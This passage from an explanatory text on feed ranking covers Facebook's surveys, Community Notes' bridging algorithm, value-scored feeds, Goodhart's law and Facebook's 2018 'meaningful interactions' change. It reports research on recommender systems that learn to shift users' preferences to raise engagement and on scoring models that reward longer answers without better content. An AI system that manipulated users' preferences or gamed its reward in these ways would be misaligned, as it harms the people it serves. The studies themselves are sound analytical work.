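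An internal analysis of the survey, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, found that the most widely seen posts, especially the top 1 to 2 per cent, had fewer "good" ratings and more "bad" ones than average. One explanation is that engagement ranking spreads harmful posts. Another is that a post with a huge audience reaches many people it was not written for, who may judge it more harshly than the author's followers would. Both could be true, and the survey averages alone can't separate the two effects.

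In the first test, the new model made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. According to the internal summary, the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds, but visits and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version. Roose and colleagues also quote a company spokesman as saying that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

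Spreading the demotion across more posts can leave the worst ones with most of their audience. In a hypothetical feed where the worst posts get 2 per cent of views, halving their audience removes 1 per cent of all views. Taking a tenth of the views from a wider group that gets 10 per cent of views, including the worst posts, removes just as many. But the worst posts would then keep 90 per cent of their audience instead of 50.

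Former employees have claimed, according to Cunningham and colleagues, that Facebook chose to ask about "the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham writes that platforms often choose survey questions this way, which explains some awkward phrasing. In Cunningham's experience, answers to most such questions often correlate negatively with objective quality, and people often rate misinformation as "informative".

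If the former employees are right, the survey is weaker evidence than it appears, because a platform that picks the question that best matches its misinformation measures can't cite the match as independent support for those measures. Choosing the question this way is defensible if the aim is to extend expert judgements to posts that no expert has checked, but it is harder to defend when the company presents the result simply as what users want.

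The tests showed that a model could predict users' judgements well enough to reduce the kind of content Facebook wanted to reduce. They did not measure whether anyone's life or the world got better. The public can also be wrong about a post's effects or have an interest in denying them. In a town that depends on a mine, an accurate report that the mine is poisoning the river might get mostly "bad for the world" ratings, although it protects people downstream.

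The question is ambiguous too. Someone who sees a report of a massacre may answer "bad for the world" about the massacre. In a survey described in *What on social media is bad for the world?*, about one in three American adults said they had recently seen such content, and they often connected it with politics, local news, health information or crime. Many feared that it would mislead people or increase hatred between groups, which is closer to what a platform needs to know. (The article gives the same four percentages for the commonest topics and the commonest fears, so one of the lists is probably wrong.)

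### Approval from both sides

In the mining town, a simple count of ratings would let the majority bury the report. Bridging makes this harder, because a post needs approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

Suppose a town is split over a plan to merge its hospital with another one, and somebody falsely claims in a post that the hospital has sold its blood reserves abroad. Of the 100 people who rate three proposed corrections, 70 oppose the merger and 30 support it.

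| Correction | Opponents who find it helpful | Supporters who find it helpful | Approval among all 100 | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blames the merger's supporters for the rumour, without evidence | 67 of 70 (96%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 70% | 53% |
| Links to the hospital's blood stock records | 45 of 70 (64%) | 20 of 30 (67%) | 65% | 65% |
| Shows, correctly, that an opponent of the merger invented the rumour | 14 of 70 (20%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 41% | 55% |

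The unsupported accusation has the highest total approval because opponents of the merger outnumber supporters. If each group counts equally, the link to the stock records ranks first.

A platform seldom knows which group each rater belongs to. Community Notes, a feature of X that began in 2021 as Birdwatch, works this out from the ratings. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe a model that predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

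r(u, n) = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The two f terms are the viewpoints of the rater and the note on a single scale. The predicted rating goes up if they have the same sign and down if they have opposite signs. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after adjusting for who rated it. In the 2022 version, X displayed a note if iₙ was at least 0.40.

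In the example, if opponents of the merger have a viewpoint of +1 and supporters −1, all raters are equally lenient, and μ is 0.2, then each note's helpfulness is the average of the two groups' ratings minus 0.2. The accusation gets 0.33, the stock records 0.45 and the exposure of the culprit 0.35, so only the link to the records appears under the post.

The real method also has to deal with notes that only one side has rated. Twitter's original rule displayed a note if at least 84 per cent of its ratings were favourable. If only opponents of the merger had rated the accusation, it would have got 96 per cent and been displayed. In the new model, those ratings could be explained either by the note's helpfulness or by its appeal to the raters' viewpoint. The fitting software penalises large values of every term, but it penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint. It therefore attributes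 only about a sixth of the note's unusual popularity to helpfulness, which gives the accusation a score of about 0.13.

The 2022 system also excluded some raters. It first gave every note a provisional label, then dropped people whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66 per cent of the time, as well as people who had written too many poorly rated notes. These filters removed about half of the raters. They protect the system from careless or malicious people, but also exclude anyone who persistently disagrees with the consensus.

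### What Community Notes has achieved

Wojcik and colleagues tested whether the notes changed what people believed. They showed Twitter users a misleading tweet, randomly either with or without a note, and asked whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. In a December 2021 survey of 7,387 people, notes chosen by the bridging method made people 41 per cent less likely to agree with the claim, compared with 22 per cent for notes that passed the 84 per cent rule. Republicans found the bridging notes more helpful than the alternatives by about 10 percentage points, and Democrats by about 3.

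The researchers used the December survey to choose between several algorithms, so its results probably overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. A new survey of 15,935 people in April 2022 found a reduction of 26 per cent. This effect is still large, and it is better validation than most quality scores have, because the survey measured a change in readers rather than just agreement among raters. The researchers would have missed the effect if they had only asked whether the tweet was accurate. They suspect that some people knew the specific claim was false but still called the tweet "accurate" because it seemed to express a larger truth.

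Notes also seem to slow the spread of misleading posts. In an experiment on Twitter, people who could see the notes on posts were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or retweet those posts. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. It compared each of the 6,757 posts that had a note displayed with posts that had spread in a similar way but whose proposed notes never qualified. A displayed note cut later reposts by 46.1 per cent but reposts over a post's whole life by only 11.6 per cent, which implies that about three quarters of the reposts had happened before the note appeared.

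The comparison was not randomised, and other studies have had conflicting results. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one analysis that found a 61 per cent reduction in spread and a later one, by the same researchers, that found no effect on engagement. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) suggests that being corrected doesn't lead people to post fewer misleading claims, although corrected accounts did get fewer replies in the following week.

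The main weakness of requiring agreement is that it keeps many accurate notes on divisive subjects from appearing. In the example, the town would never learn who invented the rumour, because too few opponents of the merger wanted to hear it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) finds that only around 10 per cent of notes reach readers, and that the share is falling. Of the notes that do appear, 30.2 per cent later disappear, most often from posts on subjects such as health and politics. Meta has copied the approach, and *Community Notes* (2025) warns that it may neglect claims that are contentious but plainly true or false.

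Bridging may also change how people rate. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the months before and after Twitter replaced the 84 per cent rule in early 2022. Contributors split less cleanly into two opposing camps afterwards, but the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32 to 39 per cent. Bertani and colleagues suggest that a negative rating may be an easy way to earn the right to write notes, since finding one flaw takes less work than checking every source. Ten independent evaluators gave notes from after the change a higher average score, 28.8 against 15.5, but with only 160 notes the difference was not statistically significant. Other things also changed on Twitter during those months, so the new rule may not have caused any of these differences.

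### From notes to posts

A note is meant only to inform readers about a particular post, so it makes sense to ask whether people on both sides find it helpful. Posts serve many purposes, but there is some evidence that approval across a divide is a good sign for them too. In 2020, Facebook found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those with a uniform one, with more respectful language and less engagement with bullying. It later found that disapproval from diverse users was useful for identifying low-quality sources.

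But two groups can agree on a post that does hardly any good. Both sides of the merger dispute would rate the clip of the dog falling into the pond highly. They can also agree on a post that harms somebody else. If both sides enjoy jokes about the town's refugees, the jokes will score well, because the model has only one scale of viewpoints and the refugees' objections don't correlate with it. Adding more scales could help, but a small group may still supply too few ratings to affect them.

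Approval from both sides is a plausible sign that a post won't worsen the particular division the model has found. It is much weaker evidence that the post benefits its viewers or anyone outside the dispute.

### Scoring the values in a post

A platform can use a language model to score posts against a written definition without first collecting thousands of labels. Researchers initially used this for narrow political purposes, such as finding posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes and ranking them lower. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports that this early work found no measurable loss of engagement, and extends the approach to 19 basic values.

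The values come from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and include caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, in which neighbouring values have similar motives and opposite ones tend to conflict. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, read each post's text, pictures and links, and gave it a score from 0 to 6 for each value. A weight between −1 and 1 then determined how much each value counted:

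value score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₉s₁₉

Suppose the model gives the blood appeal 5 for caring and the dog clip 5 for pleasure, and nothing else counts. If the woman weights caring at 1 and pleasure at 0.5, the appeal scores 5 and the dog clip 2.5. Swapping the weights reverses the scores.

The researchers checked GPT-4o's scores against 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. On average, the model's score differed from the human average by 0.95 points, while an individual rater's score differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The comparison slightly favours the model, because leaving out one rater makes the average noisier. Still, GPT-4o seems about as good as a typical person at saying which values a post expresses.

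They then tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by values. 141 American users of X answered a 57-item questionnaire on how important each value was to them. In each of four rounds, the ranking gave one of the person's most important values a weight of 1 and the other 18 a weight of 0. Participants saw 20 posts from their own X feed in this order beside 20 in X's order, and said which list contained more content reflecting that value. They were right 76.1 per cent of the time. Assuming they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the feed, they recognised it in about 52 per cent of rounds.

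In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider identified their feed 72.6 per cent of the time, and those who moved several did so 61.5 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, people who moved several sliders recognised their feed in about 23 per cent of rounds. So people may find it harder to tell whether a feed is following their weights when those weights reflect more of what they care about.

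Of these people, 47 could move all 19 sliders. In their ordinary X feeds, the strongest values were pleasure and novelty. Values with a personal focus averaged 4.14 in strength, compared with 1.55 for values with a social focus. In the feeds they designed, values such as caring, equality and tolerance rose the most, by an average of 4.47 points, while achievement, power, wealth and reputation rose by 1.27. The maximum possible rise was 42.4. The order of posts in the new feeds was almost uncorrelated with X's order.

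People's slider settings matched their questionnaire answers only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.39, so a platform can't safely take feed settings from a personality questionnaire. Both the settings and the answers may still be accurate, since a devout man may value tradition most and still not want to read about it on his phone.

Neither experiment measured whether the new feeds did people any good. Each lasted one session and mainly tested recognition, which a feed could pass even if it made its reader miserable. The model also scores the values a post *expresses*, which can differ greatly from the post's effects, and better labelling won't fix that. An appeal for a fake children's charity would get a high score for caring, and a table of bus times might get 0 on every value but help hundreds of people get to work.

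A platform could instead ask a language model how a post is likely to affect people. A capable model might well spot the fake charity and the usefulness of the timetable. But to check the model's forecasts, the platform would need posts whose effects somebody has measured, and hardly any exist. The closest check available is a trial of a whole feed. The five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested all used language-model classifiers. Together they slightly reduced affective polarisation, as Piccardi and colleagues' demotion of hostile posts had done, but did not detectably change wellbeing.

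### Whose values?

Every score of this kind depends on somebody's view of what is good. Stray and colleagues (2021) point out that platforms mostly fix the problems their designers notice, which favours the designers' social circles and moral views. The software can also add biases. Classifiers for "toxic" language have misread some remarks in ways that depend on race and gender, and popular language models tend to reflect values common in Western countries. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues admit that this bias would be hard to detect in their own system, because there is no objectively correct value score for comparison.

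The usual reply is that engagement ranking is not neutral either. Somebody at X decided that a copied link should count about forty times as much as a like, and a feed full of pleasure and novelty promotes some values over others whether or not anyone intended it. This seems right, although the 47 feeds are limited evidence for it. The researchers did not compare them with unranked posts, which may also contain more jokes than appeals for blood donations.

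But the reply only shows that a platform can't avoid choosing. It doesn't justify any particular choice. People should be more cautious about a quality score than about a prediction of clicks, because a mistaken quality score lowers the same post in everybody's feed. Click predictions differ from viewer to viewer, so a mistake about one person's taste mostly affects that person.

The methods also give power to different people. "Good for the world" surveys favour the majority of those who answer, and bridging gives each side of the main dispute nearly a veto. Sliders let viewers decide, which answers the charge of paternalism. But they also bring back the original problem, because the man who enjoys insults about the family next door can set caring to −1. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone's setting for a value can differ from the rest of the population's. That would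 protect the family a little, but it would let the population's preferences overrule his.

People who accept a score in principle may still dispute it when it affects one side more. Roose and colleagues report that Facebook employees wanted to notify people who had interacted with false news, but policy executives vetoed the idea because they feared most notices would go to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, a Facebook executive, disputed this and said the tool had not worked as well as hoped. An unequal result might come from a biased classifier, from one side sharing more false stories, or from both. Finding out which requires checking a sample of stories by a standard that both sides accept, and such a standard may not exist for the most divisive stories.

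Platforms have often avoided this argument in public. Cunningham writes that in 2020 Facebook told engineers working on the feed to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority" and to refer only to what users prefer. Cunningham sees the same habit at Jigsaw, a Google unit whose software many sites use to screen comments. Jigsaw's influential definition of a toxic comment is a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make people leave a discussion". Taken literally, this definition excludes cruel comments that are unlikely to drive people away.

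## What happens to a proxy when it becomes the target?

Suppose a platform predicts how each viewer would answer "Was this worth your time?" about each video, and ranks videos by the predicted score. When engineers checked the score on ordinary videos, those with higher scores tended to be more useful. But the feed shows only the few videos with the highest scores, and ranking by the score gives creators a reason to make videos that score well. Either of these can weaken the link between score and benefit, or even reverse it.

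### Four ways for a good score to go bad

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a proxy can fail when it becomes the target. In the simplest, "regressional Goodhart", selecting for high scores also selects for error, because a video can reach the top by being overrated as well as by being good. Suppose a video's score is its real worth to the viewer plus a random error, both normally distributed, and the error has twice the spread. Measured in standard deviations of worth, the top 1 per cent of videos score on average 5.96 above the mean, of which 1.19 is worth and 4.77 is error.

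Harder selection still helps. The top 10 per cent of videos by score are worth 0.78 more than the average video, the top 1 per cent 1.19 more and the top 0.01 per cent 1.77 more. If this were the only problem, the platform should keep choosing the highest-scoring videos, but it should not report their scores as their benefit, because that would overstate the gain fivefold. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no imperfect measure can avoid this effect.

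"Extremal Goodhart" occurs when a platform selects content outside the range where it tested its measure. Suppose viewers' ratings depend on a video's length in minutes, m, as 3 + 0.2m − 0.01m². Ratings rise with length up to ten minutes and then fall. The platform has data only on videos of up to six minutes, where the straight line 3.03 + 0.14m is never wrong by more than 0.06 points. Ranking by that line favours longer videos. It predicts a rating of 5.0 for a 14-minute video, which viewers would rate 3.8, the same as a six-minute one.

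More data on long videos would fix that error. The problem is harder when the relationship between ratings and usefulness changes at the extreme. Among ordinary health videos, the better-rated ones may well be more useful, but the few that nearly everybody rates 5 may be those that promise a painless cure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that such failures are harder to anticipate than selection for error, because behaviour changes sharply as selection gets stronger.

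The third mechanism, "causal Goodhart", involves changing something that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Suppose careful creators tend to list their sources. Viewers call 60 per cent of videos with a list worth their time, and 40 per cent of those without one. A fifth of videos have a list, so the overall figure is 44 per cent. A list helps the platform choose among existing videos because it is a sign of a careful creator. If the platform then builds a tool that adds a list to every video, its model will predict that viewers will call 60 per cent of all videos worth their time, but if viewers don't care about the lists themselves, the figure will stay at 44 per cent.

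*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from the training of language models. If informative answers tend to be longer, a scoring model may learn to favour length, and choosing answers by its score then produces longer answers that are no better. A platform can also influence the survey answers without changing its videos, since making the "5" button bigger would probably raise ratings.

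The last mechanism, "adversarial Goodhart", requires other people with their own aims. Suppose highly rated videos tend to have calm speech, clear diagrams and a summary at the end. Of 1,000 videos with all three, ten are scams. Once sellers of useless supplements learn that the feed rewards this style, 2,000 of them each post a video that copies it. Now 2,010 of the 3,000 high-scoring videos are scams, even though the honest videos and the model haven't changed.

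Rewards can also attract people who had no such plans before. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a "cobra effect", after a possibly untrue story in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding them.

Creators can distort a score without intending to game it. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulated people who compete on a proxy but also care to some degree about the real goal. Those who do badly on the proxy may drop out, and newcomers who copy the winners replace them. Habits that raise the proxy therefore spread even if nobody chose them for that reason. On a feed, a teacher who puts accuracy before a good opening line may give up after a year without viewers.

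Braganza represents the quality of a proxy as an angle between the proxy and the goal. At 0 degrees, all effort on the proxy also serves the goal. At 60 degrees, effort aimed only at the proxy does half as much for the goal as effort aimed at the goal itself, since cos 60° = 0.5. Beyond 90 degrees, effort on the proxy harms the goal. In the simulations, corruption levelled off at a point that depended on how much of the goal the proxy captured and how strongly people cared about doing their job well. This is somewhat reassuring for a platform with many conscientious creators, but the model's settings do not come from data on any feed.

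### When errors are occasionally enormous

Selection for error looked harmless in the example above because the errors followed a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show how much depends on that assumption. They write the measure as the goal plus an error:

M = G + ξ

M is the score, G is the real worth and ξ is the error, which in most of their results is independent of G. If ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal, the correlation between measure and goal is

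ρ = 1 / √(1 + ε²)

They then ask what happens as a platform chooses a smaller and smaller share of posts by M.

If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, stricter selection always raises the average goal among the chosen posts, but by smaller and smaller steps. Within the chosen group, the correlation between the score and the goal falls towards zero, though extremely slowly, so the score becomes less useful for telling good posts from better ones.

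The result is different if the goal has a maximum and the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. The table compares two scores for videos whose worth is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Both scores have a correlation of 0.9 with worth, but one has normally distributed errors and the other has errors that follow a power law, where an error twice as large is only about six times rarer.

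| Videos chosen | Average worth, normal errors | Average worth, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 50 |
| Top 50% | 73 | 74 |
| Top 10% | 89 | 90 |
| Top 1% | 94 | 78 |
| Top 0.1% | 95 | 63 |
| Top 0.01% | 96 | 56 |

When the feed selects the top 10 per cent of videos or a larger share, the heavy-tailed score is slightly better, so an engineer who tested both scores at 10 per cent would have no reason to prefer the other score. Selecting a smaller share than that makes the heavy-tailed feed steadily worse, until the chosen videos are no better than random ones.

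For example, a video with a score of 150 may be a good one worth 90 with an error of 60, or a poor one worth 10 with an error of 140. Under the normal distribution, an error of 140 is so much rarer than one of 60 that the poor video is practically impossible. Under the power law, it is only about 19 times rarer. For a score of 1,000, the good video needs an error of 910 and the poor one an error of 990, which is nearly as common under the power law. No video is worth more than 100, so a score of 1,000 shows that the error is huge but gives almost no information about the video's worth.

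From this case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive the rule of thumb that the share of candidates chosen should be at least ε. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent. Safely choosing the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of about 0.99995, which no measure of human benefit will reach.

The rule applies when the goal has a maximum and the errors follow a power law and are independent of the goal. It does not apply to normal errors, and it can be too strict even where it does apply. At a correlation of 0.9, selection would stop at roughly the top half, but average worth in the table keeps rising until about the top tenth. One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers. At that correlation, ε is 4.9, so under the rule there would be no selection. This is not a reason to prefer a random feed, because a score that weak still helps if its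 errors are normal.

Nobody has measured the tails that determine which case a real feed resembles. A rating from 1 to 5 seems safer because it can be wrong by at most four points, whereas counts of shares or minutes watched have no ceiling, and a coordinated group can push them very high. The goal has a tail too, since a few posts may do a huge amount of good, as the appeal for blood donors might. If such posts are more common than equally large errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the measure works best at the extreme.

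But harm can also have a heavy tail. Suppose a viewer gives five stars to a video that persuades her to stop taking insulin. The rating is within its normal range, but the gap between it and the video's real worth is enormous because the video is so harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise this possibility but call their discussion of it somewhat speculative, because the error then depends on the goal and most of their theorems don't apply. They do prove that if the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, the average value of the goal among the chosen options can fall without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

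*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) looks more closely at dependence between the goal and the error. If both are normally distributed, dependence changes little, and harder selection still raises the goal as long as the goal varies more than the error. In an example where large errors are heavy-tailed and tend to accompany low values of the goal, selection drives the goal towards its minimum, rather than back to the average as in the table. The goal falls faster when the tail is less heavy. So a thinner tail isn't always safer, and it matters just as much whether the overrated posts are random or bad.

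### Wishes that drift towards what was shown

So far the viewer's idea of a good video has stayed the same. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a user whose stated wishes move towards whatever the feed has shown. Each item is just a number, which might stand for how sensational a video is. The user's own taste, θ, is 0.2. After t items, what the user says they want is

θₜ = (aθ + x₁ + … + xₜ) / (a + t)

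where x₁ to xₜ are the items shown so far, and a is how firmly the user holds to their own taste. If the feed shows 20 items with a value of 1, a user with a = 50 now wants 0.43. A user with a = 5 wants 0.84, more than four times the original taste.

After each item, the user says whether the next one should be higher or lower, and the feed moves in that direction by ω/t, where t is the round number. The steps therefore shrink over time, and a larger ω makes each one bigger. Satisfaction in each round is 1 / (0.00001 + (θₜ − xₜ)²), which is higher the closer the item is to what the user wants at that moment. The designer has to choose the ω that maximises total satisfaction over 100 rounds.

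The designer knows the user's taste but thinks a is 50 when it is really 5, so the measure is the satisfaction of someone much harder to influence than the real user. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 values of ω and found a correlation of 0.8 between the measure and the goal, which most engineers would be very pleased with. However, the value of ω that the measure ranked first scored only 986 on the goal, while the best value scored 56,539.

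This proves that the option with the highest score can still have a bad result, even when scores and results are highly correlated across many options. The designer's only mistake was about how easily the user's wishes drift, and a test on records from an older feed might not reveal it.

The simulation can't show how often this happens or how large the loss would be on a real feed. The 57-fold gap is largely due to the formula for satisfaction. An item 0.1 away from the user's wish scores about 100 points, one 0.01 away scores about 9,000, and an exact match scores 100,000, more than the best total. A value of ω can therefore score very highly because of just one or two near-exact matches. Real viewers are surely more forgiving of near misses. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the example is not compelling evidence about practice, only a sign that the risk can't be excluded.

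Feeds learn from reactions they have caused. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a field experiment on video recommendations in which bedtime reminders from celebrities raised late-night use by 14.75 per cent, apparently because users' reactions to the reminders revealed a taste for celebrity videos.

### What the score leaves out

A "worth your time" score may be accurate about the viewer but leave out effects on other people and society. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why leaving these effects out may not be safer than measuring them badly, even though a bad measure could push the platform in the wrong direction.

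One of their examples is a feed with four qualities: advertising revenue, meaningful interactions, variety and the wellbeing of the community. The feed's total value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and interactions are the easiest to measure, so the designers optimise only those two. The table follows such a feed from an invented starting point. The two measured qualities are always equal to each other, and so are the two omitted ones.

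| Stage | Each measured quality | Each omitted quality | Score being optimised | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Maximum score | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the incomplete score helps at first. The feed had too little of the measured qualities, so adding more of them raises the total from 16 to 20. Further optimisation then undoes the gain. The last step raises the score by only 0.14 and lowers the total by 1.86. The optimiser still takes that step because losses in the omitted qualities don't lower the score.

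In this example the omitted qualities stop at zero, so the damage is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the total can fall below any level you name, whichever qualities the designers include, if several conditions hold:

- People value every quality, and the objective leaves out at least one.
- The qualities compete for limited resources, so that more of one eventually means less of another.
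- Pushing far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted quality can fall far enough to do that much damage.
- The objective stays fixed, and the system pursues it as far as possible.

They show that if the third condition does not hold, there is some incomplete objective that a system can pursue to the limit without this collapse.

A feed meets some of these conditions better than others. Places near the top are limited, but qualities don't always compete for them. A video can be both funny and accurate, and removing spam may improve all four qualities together. The qualities conflict once the easy improvements have run out. The collapse is guaranteed only as the score approaches its theoretical maximum, which no feed reaches, so raising the score may still improve a real platform's feed overall.

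Platforms also change their objectives often, as X does with its weights. This helps only if somebody notices that an omitted quality is falling. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, regular changes produce steady improvement when a person can see the state of all the qualities and, before the system has moved far, change the objective to favour those that matter most at that point. A team that replaces one viewer survey with another changes the objective but still omits the effects on people who aren't viewers, such as the patient who needs blood.

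*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems far more capable than those that rank feeds. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed and imperfect objective causes a catastrophe, while random behaviour is harmless and the right amount of capability produces something valuable. The paper's definition of catastrophe has little to do with feeds, but in both models, getting better at pursuing the score helps up to a point and then does harm.

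### Changing the viewer instead of the feed

A recommender can raise its score by finding videos that suit the viewer better, or by changing the viewer into someone who is easier to suit. A person with a mild interest in many things is hard to predict, while a devoted fan of one football club will click on anything about the club. If the system learns to maximise engagement over months rather than minutes, it may get more engagement by turning viewers into devoted fans than by matching videos to their existing interests, even though nobody designed it to change them.

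In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who chose items according to their tastes, and whose tastes then shifted towards ones the feed seemed likely to satisfy. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The researchers compared two recommenders, one that maximised engagement with the next item and one that maximised it over the long run. They judged the items users chose against three sets of tastes: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

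| Recommender | Judged by tastes at the time | Judged by initial tastes | Judged by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next item | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises all three standards over the long run | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender is clearly the best by the usual standard, engagement. It is also the one whose users ended up with items that their earlier selves would not have valued at all. It would still look like a success on an engagement chart, which shows only the first column. The last recommender gives up some engagement and does far better on the other two standards, as expected, since the researchers had added them to its objective.

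The simulation shows that a system can have such an incentive and act on it, but not that any platform's system does. Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up that rewarded changing people's tastes, and they note that real tastes probably change in more complicated ways. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

Measuring over a longer period, as earlier chapters advise, exposes clickbait because disappointed viewers eventually leave. But it also gives a system time to gain reward by changing people's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in a simple class of models, a system optimising over a long enough period will change someone's preferences if the average reward afterwards is higher than the best available without the change. A short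 period removes that incentive but restores the one for clickbait, and no length avoids both in every case.

### Does a changed viewer's approval count?

In one of their examples, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them and values the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he values each one after that at +100. If the feed shows him ten, his ratings as he sees them add up to +800. Before he converted, Bob would have valued all ten at −1,000, and afterwards he would value them at +1,000. All three totals are correct, but by two of them the feed did him good and by the other it did him harm.

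The original Bob's opinion is not obviously the only one that should count. Suppose the teenager who takes up the guitar after watching a video thought at first that music was a waste of time, disliked the first lesson, and has loved every one since. His numbers could be exactly the same as Bob's, yet hardly anyone would say that the video had wronged him. Carroll and colleagues likewise say of their own example that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable.

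They compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences a system should serve and find problems with all of them. Five are especially relevant to feeds, because the proxies in earlier chapters implicitly rely on rules close to some of them.

| Whose judgement counts | Nearest equivalent on a feed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer at each moment | Clicks, or a survey straight after each video | Changing the viewer pays if later approval outweighs early dislike |
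| The viewer at the end | Asking after six months whether life is better | Earlier objections don't count at all |
| The viewer at the start | Sliders that someone sets once and forgets | It can hold people to tastes they would have outgrown |
| The viewer as they would have become without the system | Tastes after random recommendations | It gives no credit for changes for the better that only the feed would bring about |
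| Every version of the viewer | Acting only if all of them prefer the result to doing nothing | Often, doing nothing is the only option left |

Even serving a person's original preferences faithfully can go wrong. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves only his initial wishes would push him into it and keep him there.

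So later approval should count for something, but how much depends on what else has changed. If the teenager can now play and has friends in a band, there is evidence of benefit besides his own opinion. For Bob, the only evidence is his opinion, and he now judges the feed by a standard the feed produced. The accounts of wellbeing from the first chapter also disagree about Bob. If he enjoys his new beliefs, he is better off on the hedonic account, at least for now, but worse off on an account that values knowledge, because he believes more falsehoods than before. The account based on people getting what they want gives no answer until somebody decides whether to use Bob's earlier wants or his current ones. All three accounts cover only Bob's own wellbeing, so they leave out any effect on the neighbours he now suspects of plotting against him.

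The most cautious rule, which allows an action only when every version of the person would agree to it, is also hard to apply to a feed. The rule compares each action with doing nothing, but a feed always has to put some post at the top. Even random recommendations would change people's tastes, and so would a chronological feed, which gives the most space to whoever posts most often.

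## Where has optimising for people's approval gone wrong?

Most of the failures in the last chapter were in formulas and simulations, but Facebook provided a real case in January 2018, when it changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Outsiders know more about this change than about almost any other because the company published its reasons and measured the effect on users' wellbeing, and employees' memos about the results later leaked.

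### Facebook rewards conversation

The goal came from research on wellbeing. A month before the change, Ginsberg and Burke (2017) set out the evidence in *Hard Questions*, published on Facebook's own site. In one experiment, students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends there. A study by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University found that people who exchanged more messages and comments reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support, especially when they talked with close friends. Broadcasting status updates was not enough. Ginsberg and Burke concluded that talking with people you care about can be good for you, while reading posts without interacting may make you feel worse.

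Fortune (2018) reported that Mark Zuckerberg told product teams to stop focusing on relevant content and help people have more meaningful social interactions. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that the feed would prioritise posts that spark conversations. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared users might eventually leave, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents.

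Facebook couldn't observe whether a conversation was meaningful, so it counted interactions. In its internal points system, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a "significant" comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers based on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

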